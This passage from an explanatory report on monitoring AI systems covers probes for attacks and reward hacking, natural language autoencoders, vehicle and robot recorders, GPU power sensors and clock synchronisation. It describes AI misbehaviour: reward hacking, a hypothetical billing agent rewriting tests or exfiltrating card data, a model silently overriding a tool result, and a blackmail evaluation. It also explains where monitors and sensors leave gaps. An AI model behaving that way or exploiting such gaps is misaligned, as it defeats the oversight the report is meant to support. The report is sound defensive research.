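The mean-based linear probe found most short attacks and almost no long ones. An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others, but it still averages over the whole input, so hundreds of thousands of ordinary tokens can outweigh a short request. The MultiMax probe in the table has 20 scoring rules, called heads, and adds up the highest token score from each. It missed no long attacks, but it raised an alarm on four out of five ordinary long inputs, which would make it useless in practice. Another version of the same design had a false alarm rate of 7.76%.

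Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling-window probe for further work. It takes a weighted average over each 10-token window and keeps the highest. Training an attention probe directly on long inputs gave similar results but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

Even a false alarm rate of 1.23% is high if attacks are rare. If 100 of a million long inputs were attacks, the selected probe would find about 97 of them and raise roughly 12,300 false alarms. An operator could send the flagged inputs to a slower, more accurate classifier. Kramár and colleagues tried a version of this in which the probe classifies the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total. The combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide and many overlapped.

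The best probes perform nearly as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro while using a tiny fraction of the computation. In the main results reported by Kramár and colleagues, one version of the rolling-window probe has a weighted error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Pro. These results do not support the paper's statement that this version outperforms all the language models tested.

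The probes did worse against adaptive attacks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote short attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42.46% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65%. The probe also missed 26.25% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation. Google DeepMind used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

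The study also covers only what users send to the model. In the billing agent's case, the user's request is harmless and any problem starts with the agent's own choices, so these results provide little evidence about whether a probe would detect it.

### Goodfire's probes for reward hacking

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) comes closer to that case. Reward hacking means earning a high score on a task without doing what the task was meant to require, for example by copying an answer key. The billing agent would be reward hacking if it rewrote the company's tests to pass with the bug still in place.

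Goodfire, a company that sells tools for inspecting models, used simple synthetic code examples to find a direction in the activations that accompanies reward hacking. It took the difference between group averages, as described above. To check what the direction represents, Goodfire searched internet text for the passages that activate it most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another was about a machine-learning system that hid information to cheat on its task.

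Goodfire reports that its probes detect cases that language-model monitors miss when reading the reasoning text, and that the probes also work well on data unlike their training data. If other groups can replicate these results, that would be a strong reason to record activations as well as text, since the two kinds of monitor would fail on different cases.

Monitoring this direction might cause false alarms, because the passages that activate it only describe cheating. An agent that reads an article about manipulated benchmarks might produce a similar signal, so an engineer would still need to check what the agent did.

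Goodfire also found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of task attempts across three open-weight models and three common agent benchmarks. Its examples include recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests and copying memorised solutions. A model can recognise a test and still complete it honestly, so these percentages don't measure deliberate cheating. They also come from benchmarks, where models have more opportunity to game a score than in much ordinary work.

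### Turning activations into text

A probe returns a score for a property that its developer chose in advance. In May 2026, Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method that doesn't require choosing a property. An NLA turns an activation into a written description, then uses the description to rebuild the activation.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with three copies of one language model. The first, the target model, stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The second, the verbaliser, receives one activation and writes a description of it. The third, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a vector. Training rewards the verbaliser when this vector is close to the original activation, and teaches the reconstructor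 to produce closer vectors from the descriptions.

Both copies need initial training, because an untrained verbaliser produces nonsense. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise text snippets, including what a model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from activations and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries. This makes the descriptions readable, but may also introduce biases from the summaries.

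The standard measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

Both errors are average squared distances from the true activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstructor's error is 0.3, the fraction is 0.7. After preparation alone, the fraction was typically 0.3 to 0.4, and for the finished NLAs in the paper it was 0.6 to 0.8.

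The fraction measures only how closely one vector matches another. A fraction of 0.7 does not mean that the description contains 70% of what the model was computing, or that 70% of its claims are true. The researchers also scale all activations to the same length before comparing them, which removes any information in the lengths.

An experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 gives better evidence that the descriptions capture something real. The model was completing a rhyming couplet, and the NLA's description of its activation at the end of the first line included "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit references to refer to a mouse, rebuilt the activation, and used the difference to alter the model's computation. The model then stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The method succeeded only about half the time and sometimes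 produced odd text, but it shows that the description was connected to what the model wrote next.

In another case, closer to runtime monitoring, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer, and a separate method of tracing the computation supported this. An ordinary trace would contain the tool's result and the model's different answer, but not the reason for the difference.

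NLAs can also help investigators who don't know what they are looking for. In one test reported in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation, then asked an AI auditor to find it without access to the training data. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one.

### Invented details in the descriptions

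NLA descriptions often contain details that are not in the text the target model read. In the rhyming example, one description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than names and quotations. For example, the NLA description of a passage about Korean historical records included the name of a source that the passage did not mention. Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

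Lek, Xia and colleagues independently measured the problem in four NLAs that Anthropic released for open-weight models (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026). A language model split each description into claims and compared them with the source text.

| Target model | Claims that the source did not support or contradicted | Share of the description taken up by these claims |
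|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% |

The descriptions were still useful. Using only a description, a language model picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. It also answered questions about topic, sentiment, grammar and similar properties with 79% to 86% accuracy.

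Descriptions can be informative yet full of errors because training rewards them for helping the reconstructor, and a false detail on the right subject can do that. For example, naming the wrong Korean king still points the reconstructor toward Korean history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting related false claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims.

The two teams got different results on whether training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs. Lek and colleagues repeated the training method on three open-weight models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. The teams used different models and measures, so both results could be correct. Neither result gives operators reason to expect more of the same training to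 remove the invented details.

Lek and colleagues propose changing the reward. When a description fits several possible activations, the best reconstruction depends only on their average. A description that narrows the possibilities to two exactly opposite vectors therefore earns no more than one that rules out nothing, because the two vectors average to zero. Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, so the description can earn a reward by helping to decide which of the remaining possibilities is correct. In their tests, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims, but did not eliminate them.

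The percentages in the table need some care because a claim that the source text does not support could still be true of the activation, for example if the model was preparing to write a name that had not yet appeared. Nobody can check such claims by reading the source, and they include the claims about plans and motives that a monitor most needs.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), a single-author draft, tests whether the descriptions can separate true accounts from false ones, using the NLA's own reconstructor as the judge. The reconstructor ranked the true account above accounts of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent account with one false claim, it ranked the true one higher only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

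The second result is compatible with guessing, since it comes from only 35 cases and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. Denamganaï also treated the NLA's description as the true account, which is doubtful given how many unsupported claims Lek and colleagues found. But the judge could compare each account with the original activation, which no human reader can do.

For the billing agent, an NLA might produce a description that mentions customer payment data and a file called "cards_backup". The mention of payment data would be a reason to investigate, but the engineer should not trust the filename until it appears in the operating system's record.

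### Choosing which activations to describe

An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing all 400,000 tokens that the billing agent generated would produce about 200 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical for more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript, so a monitor has to select which tokens to describe.

This affected their results when they used an NLA to look for signs that Opus 4.6 had recognised a test as a test. They described 50 randomly chosen tokens from each transcript and marked the transcript if any description mentioned an evaluation. By this measure, the model showed signs of recognition on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. But in a test that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the NLA descriptions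 showed fewer signs than the model's own text. The model had mentioned the test in a small part of a response several thousand tokens long, and the random sample apparently missed it in many cases. Even descriptions of tokens right next to the mention did not always refer to a test.

The odds would be much worse in the billing agent's session, where a random sample of 50 tokens has about a 0.5% chance of including any part of a 40-token passage. An operator could run a probe on every token and use the NLA only where the probe's score is highest. This would give the engineer a readable description of the suspicious passages, but the NLA would not be run on passages where the probe missed a problem.

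## Recording physical sensors and computer hardware

A language model produces text and activations in discrete steps, so an operator can in principle record every step. Movement, light and electrical power change continuously, but most sensors measure them only at intervals. The operator has no record of an event that starts and ends between two measurements, even if they store every measurement.

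### Sensor rates and recording rates

The delivery robot's sensors record at typical rates, with about 30 camera frames, 10 to 20 laser scanner sweeps, and 100 to several hundred motion sensor readings a second. A robot with an arm also has joint sensors, which report the angle of each joint and sometimes the force on it. These often take 100 to 1,000 readings a second because the motor controller uses them to correct the arm's movement. Touch sensors vary the most. One that photographs the dents in a soft fingertip works at camera speed, while one that detects slipping from tiny vibrations may need more than 1,000 readings a second. These rates are engineering rules of thumb, and a sensor's data sheet gives its exact rate.

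A recorder often keeps far fewer readings than the sensor takes. The minimum recording rates below come from *Intelligent and connected vehicle*, a draft standard for self-driving vehicles from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

| Signal | Minimum recordings a second |
|---|---|
| Forward and sideways acceleration | 50 |
| Vehicle speed | 10 |
| Position and speed of detected objects | 10 |
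| Images of the surroundings | 4 |
| Steering and speed requested by the driving software | 4 |
| Rate of turning | 2 |
| Driver's pedals, steering wheel and seat belt | 2 |

A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves about 4.2 metres between images recorded at four per second. The ministry circulated this draft for comment, and the standard China adopted in 2024 may set different rates.

### The sampling theorem

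The sampling rate a recorder needs depends on how fast the signal changes. According to the sampling theorem, a recorder can capture a signal fully only if it samples at more than twice the signal's highest frequency. A vibration at 9 hertz (Hz), or 9 cycles per second, therefore needs more than 18 samples a second.

Suppose a loose wheel mount makes the delivery robot shake at 9 Hz. The motion sensor takes 200 readings a second, which is enough to capture the shaking, but the operator saves space by keeping only every 20th reading, or 10 a second. Between two saved readings, the vibration completes nine-tenths of a cycle, which leaves it at the same point as moving one-tenth of a cycle backwards. Ten of these steps take one second and make one full cycle, so the record shows a vibration of 1 Hz.

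The same result follows from the formula for a vibration. The robot saves reading number n at n/10 seconds, when a 9 Hz vibration has the value

cos(2π × 9 × n/10) = cos(2πn − 2π × n/10) = cos(2π × 1 × n/10)

The last expression is a 1 Hz vibration. The 2πn drops out because n is a whole number, and whole turns do not change a cosine. The first six readings are therefore identical:

| Time in seconds | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
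|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 Hz vibration | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 |
| 1 Hz vibration | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 |

Engineers call this effect aliasing. It can do more harm than a gap in the data because the record looks complete. An engineer who saw a slow 1 Hz sway might spend days on the steering software and never check the wheel mount. Analyzing the saved readings alone could not correct the mistake.

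The usual way to prevent this is to filter out frequencies above half the new sampling rate before discarding any readings. Here the filter would remove vibrations above 5 Hz, so the record would contain neither the real shaking nor the false sway. If the operator wants to know about the shaking, the robot can calculate its strength each second from all 200 readings and store that number.

Sampling at exactly twice a signal's highest frequency can fail to capture it. Ten readings a second of a 5 Hz vibration could all fall when it crosses zero, leaving a flat line in the record. Engineers usually sample well above this rate because real filters do not cut off sharply and real signals rarely have a clear highest frequency.

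Recorders can also miss brief events. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) noted in *Event Data Recorders* (2024) that a 2 Hz recorder can miss a driver pressing and releasing the brake in less than half a second. If the driver touches the brake for 0.3 seconds, a 2 Hz recorder has a 60% chance of taking a reading during that time, while a 10 Hz recorder would take about three readings.

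### Ring buffers

High sampling rates produce a lot of data, most of it about uneventful driving. Many recorders therefore use a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory that holds only the latest readings. A buffer for 20 seconds at 10 readings a second has 200 slots, so reading 201 replaces reading 1. When a trigger event occurs, such as sudden deceleration, the recorder copies the buffer into permanent memory. The operator gets the readings from just before the event without having to predict it or store the whole journey.

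The copying can fail if the recorder loses power. In car crash recorders, as NHTSA describes them, the buffer is in memory that needs power, and a crash may cut off the main battery. Capacitors, which store a small electrical charge, then have to keep the recorder running until the copying is finished. China's draft allows some data to be lost if a collision interrupts the normal power supply, but the recorder must still keep the data up to the start of the event.

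Data is more often lost because no trigger fires, so the lack of a saved event is weak evidence that nothing happened. Suppose the delivery robot brushes a child's arm at walking pace, too gently to reach the threshold. Twenty seconds later, it has overwritten every reading of the contact. If a parent complains the next day, the operator may have the start and end times of the trip but no images.

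The operator could lower the threshold, but then every kerb might trigger a recording. If the robot hits 40 kerbs in an 8-hour day and can store five events, each record lasts about an hour before a later one replaces it. China's draft, which requires space for at least five events, reduces this problem by ranking them. A record of a possible collision cannot overwrite one of an actual collision, and the recorder locks records of serious collisions so that later events cannot replace them.

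Ring buffers are also poor at capturing causes that develop slowly. If mud builds up on the robot's camera over an hour, a 20-second buffer contains only images taken after the camera was already dirty. A second record at a low rate, perhaps one image a minute, would show when the mud appeared. Operators can also give remote staff a button to save the buffer when they notice something the trigger does not detect.

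### The United States rule on crash recorders

Cars provide the best-documented use of ring buffers because governments specify what car recorders must keep. In the United States, 49 CFR Part 563 covers event data recorders, which save data from just before and during a crash. Carmakers don't have to install one, but in most light vehicles, any recorder they do install must meet the standard. NHTSA estimates that 99.5% of model year 2021 light vehicles have a compliant recorder.

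The 2024 amendment lengthened the record before a crash from 5 seconds to 20 and raised the rate from 2 Hz to 10 Hz. Each signal will therefore have 200 readings instead of 10. The change applies to seven signals:

- vehicle speed
- accelerator or engine throttle
- whether the brake is on
- engine speed
- anti-lock braking activity
- stability control
- steering input

Only the first three are compulsory. The other four have to meet the new duration and rate if the carmaker chooses to record them.

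The original deadline was 1 September 2027, but NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) postponed it. A quarter of each large manufacturer's vehicles with recorders must comply from 1 September 2028. The share rises by 25 percentage points each year and reaches 100% on 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032, and vehicles built in several stages until 2033. Until the new requirements apply to a model, its recorder can still comply by recording 5 seconds of data at 2 Hz.

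NHTSA based the new duration on research by Virginia Tech. In the crashes the researchers studied, the 5-second record missed the start of steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of crashes in which a car left the road. They then used data from cars with continuous recording and found that 20 seconds would cover the driver's actions before a crash in 90% of cases.

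General Motors disputed the need for 20 seconds and considered 8 more than sufficient. SAE International, an engineering association, argued that the extra time would almost always show steady driving, and that the older cars in the study lacked safety systems such as automatic braking. Intersection crashes account for much of the increase, since 12.3 seconds would be enough for the other two crash types. The evidence for 20 seconds is therefore strongest for intersection crashes, where a driver's mistake may begin well before the impact. The case for recording at 10 Hz is simpler, because a driver can brake more than once within half a second.

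For monitoring AI, which signals are recorded matters more than how long they are recorded. The required data can show that a car slowed down, but not whether a driver-assistance system was on, which objects it had detected or what braking it commanded. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, told NHTSA that fully understanding crashes involving these systems would require more data. NHTSA replied that new signals were outside the scope of this amendment and that it might consider them later.

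The longer record could reduce what some cars store about their software. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, warned that some manufacturers might free up memory by dropping optional signals, including the status of driver-assistance systems. NHTSA was then proposing a one-year deadline, and the later dates reduce the pressure to drop those signals.

The recorder also misses some crashes because it usually saves data only if one reaches a set severity or deploys an airbag. A car can seriously injure a pedestrian without slowing down much, and some safety groups and insurers asked NHTSA to change the threshold to include crashes with people outside the vehicle.

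### UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No 157* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane-keeping systems, which control a car's speed and steering on some roads for extended periods without further commands from the driver. Each car must have a data storage system for automated driving, which logs events such as the lane-keeping system switching on or off, alerting the driver to take over, or starting an emergency manoeuvre. Each entry contains the type of event, the time and, where relevant, the reason.

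This kind of recorder logs events and stores nothing between them, whereas an aircraft's black box stores continuous measurements, although *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research company TRL, compares the two. If the lane-keeping system lets the vehicle drift toward a lorry and then corrects its course without an emergency manoeuvre, the recorder may not create an entry. If the system starts an emergency manoeuvre, the log shows when, but not which objects the system had detected or what other manoeuvres it had evaluated.

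This partly reflects the purpose of the log. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the responsible UN working group wanted data to evaluate safety and determine when the automated system was in control. Determining why the system made a particular decision requires much more data.

Newer UN documents cover more data. In 2025, a UN forum endorsed guidance for more highly automated vehicles. According to IGARR's *United Nations new regulation for emergency lane keeping system* (2025), the guidance lists perception, decision-making and control among the types of data to capture. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the *DSSAD guidance document* describes combining time-stamped events with continuous data around triggers such as collisions.

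The UN is also close to adopting a broader regulation on automated driving systems. It received the draft on 28 July 2026, and countries have six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. A correction proposed in April 2026 would require camera images from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it. In March 2026, the working group was still trying to clarify what should count as a near miss and how recording near misses would improve safety.

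### China's standard

China's rule requires vehicles to record more about the driving software than the US rule or Regulation 157 does. The final standard, GB 44497-2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. SESEC (2024), a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists it as mandatory. *Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024), from China's State Administration for Market Regulation, divides recorders into two types. Type I recorders save data around particular events, while Type II recorders run continuously whenever the automated system is active. Cars and light vans can have either type, but buses and heavier lorries must have Type II.

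The main triggers for a Type I recorder are a collision and a request from the driving software for hard braking, meaning deceleration of more than 5 m/s². In the ministry's draft, the recorder saves data from up to 15 seconds before the event to at most 5 seconds after it. A Type II recorder must hold at least 8 hours of data before overwriting the oldest.

The braking trigger captures near misses that a crash recorder would not save, but it depends on the software detecting the danger. If the software fails to detect a cyclist and the vehicle passes within a few centimetres, the software would not request hard braking in response, so a Type I recorder may save nothing. The most serious perception errors could therefore leave the least evidence, unless they cause a collision. A Type II recorder would still have the images if someone retrieves them within the next 8 hours of automated driving.

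Even a complete record under the draft omits the other paths the software considered, its predictions of where people would move, and its reasons for choosing one path. It stores the steering and speed that the software requested and, for each detected object, only the most likely type. If the software calculated a 55% chance that an object was a plastic bag and a 45% chance that it was a child, the recorder would store "plastic bag", and an investigator could not tell that the software had rated a child almost as likely.

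The three rules compare as follows, with the Chinese durations taken from the draft:

| Rule | What the recorder saves | Software decisions it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US Part 563, as amended | 20 seconds before a serious crash, at 10 Hz | Whether driver assistance was on, what it detected and what it requested |
| UN Regulation 157 | Single entries when the system changes state or meets a listed event | Detected objects and ordinary steering or braking choices between entries |
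| China, Type I | Up to 15 seconds before and 5 seconds after a collision or a request for hard braking | Rejected paths, predictions and reasons, and all detail when no trigger fires |
| China, Type II | At least the latest 8 hours of automated driving | Rejected paths, predictions and reasons |

### Detecting failures in learned robot policies

Some of the information that vehicle recorders discard can help predict failures. A robot policy is a program that turns camera images and other inputs into movements. In many recent robots, the policy is a neural network trained on demonstrations, so its developers cannot list in advance all the ways it might fail.

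The thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, a monitor that checks for two kinds of failure. The first is erratic behaviour. Many learned policies plan a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, carry out part of it and then plan again. Suppose the delivery robot plans eight movements, makes four and plans another eight. The last four movements of the old plan cover the same moments as the first four of the new one, so a monitor can compare them. If the old plan goes left around a bin and the new one goes right, the robot may keep switching and drive into the bin.

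A sound policy can also switch plans, because both routes around the bin may be equally good. Sentinel therefore compares the whole range of plans that the policy might produce at each step. If that range still includes both routes as reasonable options, it has hardly changed, and the monitor does not raise an alarm. Developers need only a set of successful runs to establish how much change is normal.

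The second kind of failure is steady progress toward the wrong result, such as driving smoothly to the wrong house. The first check misses these failures because successive plans agree with one another. To detect them, Sentinel gives video of the robot and a task description to a vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, and asks it whether the robot is making progress.

In tests on simulated and real robots, the two checks together detected 18% more failures than either did alone, which is good evidence that they catch different problems. The tests are weaker evidence of how well the checks would work for a robot on a busy pavement, where conditions may differ from those in the successful runs. Unfamiliar but harmless conditions, such as snow, could make the policy's plans less consistent and cause false alarms.

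*ActProbe* (2026) uses a simpler method, calculating only how well a robot's successive movement plans agree and how large the planned movements are. The paper concludes that these two numbers are sufficient to anticipate failures. Monitoring them would take few resources, since it needs neither video nor a second model. But both numbers could be normal for a robot that drives steadily to the wrong house, so an operator should test that kind of failure separately before relying on them.

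*SAFE* (2025) works more like the probes in the previous section. It reads the internal activations of a vision-language-action model, a policy that follows written instructions, and scores how likely the robot is to fail. It learns from both successful and failed runs, and was tested on tasks that were not in the training data. It requires access to the model's activations, which a company that buys a finished robot may not have.

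These methods also affect what an operator should record. China's draft requires operators to record the movement that the software requested at each moment, but not the plans it made and replaced. An investigator with only that record could not check whether successive plans had conflicted. Keeping each plan in the delivery robot's ring buffer for a few seconds would preserve that evidence and use little storage, because a plan is much smaller than a camera image.

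### Power readings from Nvidia chips

The computers that run AI models have sensors too, including ones for temperature and power. An operator might use power readings to notice that a chip is busy when it should be idle, which could mean that somebody is running an unauthorised program. But these readings can have large gaps.

Yang and Adámek (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested the built-in power sensors of more than 70 Nvidia graphics processors, the chips on which most large AI models run. The tests covered every generation since Nvidia introduced power measurement. On the A100 and H100, which data centres use widely for AI, the sensor measured power during only 25% of the running time. Power use could be very different during the other 75%, and Nvidia's standard reporting tool, nvidia-smi, would not show it.

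The sensor produces about 10 new values a second, and each value covers roughly 25 milliseconds out of every 100. Suppose a program makes the chip use 600 watts for 25 milliseconds and 200 watts for the next 75, then repeats. The true average is 300 watts, but the sensor reports 600 if it measures only the busy periods and 200 if it measures only the quieter ones. This is another case of aliasing, and taking more readings from the same sensor wouldn't correct it while the program's cycle stays in step with the sensor's.

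Gaps in power measurement hardly matter when an unauthorised program runs all night, because it will raise thousands of readings. But a single burst of 50 milliseconds has a 25% chance of falling entirely within a gap. Even when the rise in power is clear, the operator needs the operating system's record to identify the program responsible.

*PowerSensor3* (2025), a paper about an open-source measuring device, reports that an Nvidia driver update in May 2023 added instantaneous power readings. Before that, Nvidia's software typically returned only averages, which blur a peak into the surrounding period. The chips still supply only about 10 new values a second, so most short peaks remain unobserved.

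The 25% figure may not apply to newer chips, because the share varied among the chips Yang and Adámek tested, and they published their results before Nvidia released its Blackwell generation. An operator can check a new chip by running a program that switches between heavy and light work at known times, then comparing the readings with the schedule.

Built-in sensors can provide frequent readings. *PowerSensor3* cites a study of an older AMD graphics processor that updated its power estimate every millisecond. Researchers who use Nvidia's sensor often repeat a short calculation many times to collect enough readings, but a monitor cannot prolong a customer's work this way. The alternative is an external meter on the chip's power supply, such as PowerSensor3, which can take up to 20,000 readings a second. That is fast enough to record the 25-millisecond peaks in full, but the operator has to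 install the extra hardware on every machine it monitors.

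## Combining the records: clocks, identifiers and contradictions

A chip's power readings and the operating system's record of running programs share no identifier, so an operator can match them only by their timestamps. Records from agent software are easier to join because they can carry a common trace identifier, but only if every program along the way passes it on.

### Offset and drift

The offset between two clocks is the difference between the times they show at the same moment. Drift is how fast the offset grows. The quartz clock in an ordinary computer may gain or lose 20 microseconds every second. At that rate, a clock that starts out correct is wrong by 50 milliseconds after about 42 minutes and by more than half a second after 8 hours.

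Suppose the clock that stamps the delivery robot's camera frames is 50 milliseconds ahead of the clock that stamps its position. A frame shows a post 2 metres ahead. The software combines the frame with the robot's position 50 milliseconds later, by which time the robot has moved

1.5 m/s × 0.05 s = 0.075 m

The software therefore places the post 7.5 centimetres farther along the pavement than it is. The error is larger when the robot turns. At 90 degrees a second, it turns 4.5 degrees in 50 milliseconds, so an object 4 metres away appears about 31 centimetres to the side of its true position. In the combined record, a child standing in the robot's path could appear to be outside it.

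Timestamps can be wrong even if the clocks agree. Some cameras stamp a frame when it reaches the computer, which may be tens of milliseconds after the shutter opened. The operator can measure this delay with an event that another sensor also records. When the robot hits a kerb, the motion sensor records a jolt and the camera image jumps. If the image jumps 50 milliseconds late at every kerb, the operator can subtract 50 milliseconds from the camera's timestamps. Measuring the delay takes several kerbs, because at 30 frames a second a single jump only narrows the time down to a window of about 33 milliseconds.

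### How computers synchronise their clocks

Most computers use the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which asks a server for the time and corrects for the delay on the network. Suppose the robot exchanges one message with a time server:

| Event | Clock | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Robot sends a request | Robot's | 0 ms |
| Server receives it | Server's | 80 ms |
| Server sends a reply | Server's | 81 ms |
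| Robot receives it | Robot's | 61 ms |

The exchange took 61 milliseconds, including 1 at the server, so the messages spent 60 on the network. NTP assumes that each direction took half of that time. The request would then have arrived when the robot's clock showed 30 and the server's showed 80, so the robot's clock is 50 milliseconds behind.

If the request actually took 50 milliseconds and the reply 10, the robot's clock is only 30 milliseconds behind, and the correction introduces an error of 20 milliseconds. The robot can't detect this, because the four readings would be the same in either case. But the error cannot exceed half the total time the messages spend on the network, here 30 milliseconds, so NTP programs take repeated measurements and favour those with short delays.

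The Precision Time Protocol (PTP) reduces these errors by using network equipment that timestamps messages as they leave and arrive and can account for the time they wait along the way. The errors below are rough figures for a well-configured system.

| Method | Typical error | Distance the robot moves in that time |
|---|---|---|
| NTP over the internet | 10 milliseconds | 1.5 centimetres |
| NTP on a local network | 1 millisecond | 1.5 millimetres |
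| PTP with suitable equipment | 1 microsecond | 0.0015 millimetres |

A robot on a mobile connection may keep time much less accurately than the first row suggests, because the connection's delays are long and uneven. To combine data from its own sensors, the robot only needs its clocks to agree with each other, which PTP can achieve on its internal network. The correct time of day matters when an investigator compares the robot's records with outside records, such as footage from a shop's security camera.

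Larger clock errors are acceptable when monitoring software agents, but they can still cause problems. The billing agent's script started at 14:12:07 and ran for 2 seconds. If the company's firewall clock is 3 seconds slow, any connections the script made would be logged with times before it started. An engineer who searched only those 2 seconds would miss them. Searching a minute on either side would find them, along with the connections of every other program that was busy at the time.

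Correcting a clock can also damage a record. If the computer sets its clock back by 3 seconds while the script is running, the script appears to finish before it starts. Recording software can prevent this by recording the time of day only at the start and measuring durations with a monotonic clock, which only counts forward.

### Passing on a trace identifier

A trace identifier makes it possible to join records without relying on timestamps. Web services commonly pass it in a header, a line of information attached to a request. The World Wide Web Consortium's Trace Context standard defines a header that contains the trace's identifier, the identifier of the span that made the request, and a flag showing whether the caller may have recorded trace data.

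Suppose the billing agent starts a sub-agent, which asks the company's test server to run some tests. The identifiers pass along as follows:

1. The agent's software creates trace identifier T and a span for the whole task.
2. It records the model call as a span in trace T. The model's reply requests a sub-agent.
3. It records the handoff as another span and sends that span's identifier to the sub-agent, along with T.
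4. The sub-agent creates its own spans in trace T, with the handoff as their parent.
5. When it calls the test server, it sends T and the identifier of its current span. The server records its work under that span.

An engineer who finds a file deletion in the test server's record can then follow the parent spans back to the billing agent's task. The parent spans may not lead to the model reply that requested the sub-agent, because the model call and the handoff can both be direct children of the task. To connect the reply to the handoff, the engineer needs the tool-call identifier that appears in both the reply and the tool's span. The reply is recorded only if operators have switched on content recording.

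The identifier can get lost in several places:

- **Scripts.** A script that the agent starts from its command tool doesn't receive a web header. The wrapper could put the identifier in the script's settings, but the script would also need code to use it.
- **Queues.** If the agent leaves a job for another program to collect later, the identifier has to be stored with the job.
- **Suppliers.** An outside server may ignore the header or start a trace of its own.
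- **Combined work.** A server may answer requests from five agents with a single database query. A span has only one parent, so the server needs to record separate links to the other four requests.

The agent logs in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* are separate because of this kind of gap. The agents delegate tasks through Agent2Agent, a standard for communication between agents, and the paper notes that passing the trace's details through the same channel would make requests directly traceable. The paper lists logs for only five of the system's six agents, so even joining the logs perfectly could leave out what the sixth did.

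Identifiers can also connect traces to other kinds of record. In a gateway from the data company Snowflake, each cost record has a request identifier that also appears in the trace, so an engineer can find the request that caused an unexpected charge. If the agent has its own spans, the gateway's spans are nested under them.

Combining records from different products can hide differences in how much detail they contain. Help Net Security's *Agent Beacon* (2026) describes an open-source program that converts records from several coding agents into one event log. For the coding tool Cursor, the program can collect only the details that Cursor exposes. Two sessions may therefore look equally complete in the combined log even though far less was collected from one of them.

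### Putting events in order

Suppose one sub-agent rewrites a test at a recorded time of 14:20:05.100, and another, on a different computer, runs the tests at a recorded time of 14:20:05.120. If each clock could be wrong by 50 milliseconds in either direction, the tests may have run before the rewrite. The order is certain only when the timestamps differ by more than the two possible errors combined, which is 100 milliseconds here.

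Messages provide better evidence of the order of events because a computer cannot receive a message before another has sent it. Some systems use a logical clock, a counter that each computer increases at every event and attaches to its messages. If the first computer sends a message with the number 7 and the second computer's counter is at 3, the second sets its counter to 8. An event that causes another therefore always has the lower number, though two events with different numbers may be unrelated.

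If no chain of messages connects the rewrite and the test run, the engineer can't tell from these counters which came first. The engineer would need a record from something both sub-agents used. For example, a file server that numbers each version of the test could show which version the second sub-agent opened.

Events recorded in an impossible order can reveal clock errors. If a trace shows the test server receiving a request 40 milliseconds before the sub-agent sent it, the server's clock must be at least 40 milliseconds behind the sub-agent's. The trace also contains the times the reply was sent and received, so an engineer can estimate the offset with the calculation NTP uses.

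### When the transcript and the network log disagree

Records may contradict each other even after their times and identifiers match. For example, an engineer checking whether the billing agent uploaded the card file may find conflicting records.

| Transcript | Network log | Possible explanations | Record to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
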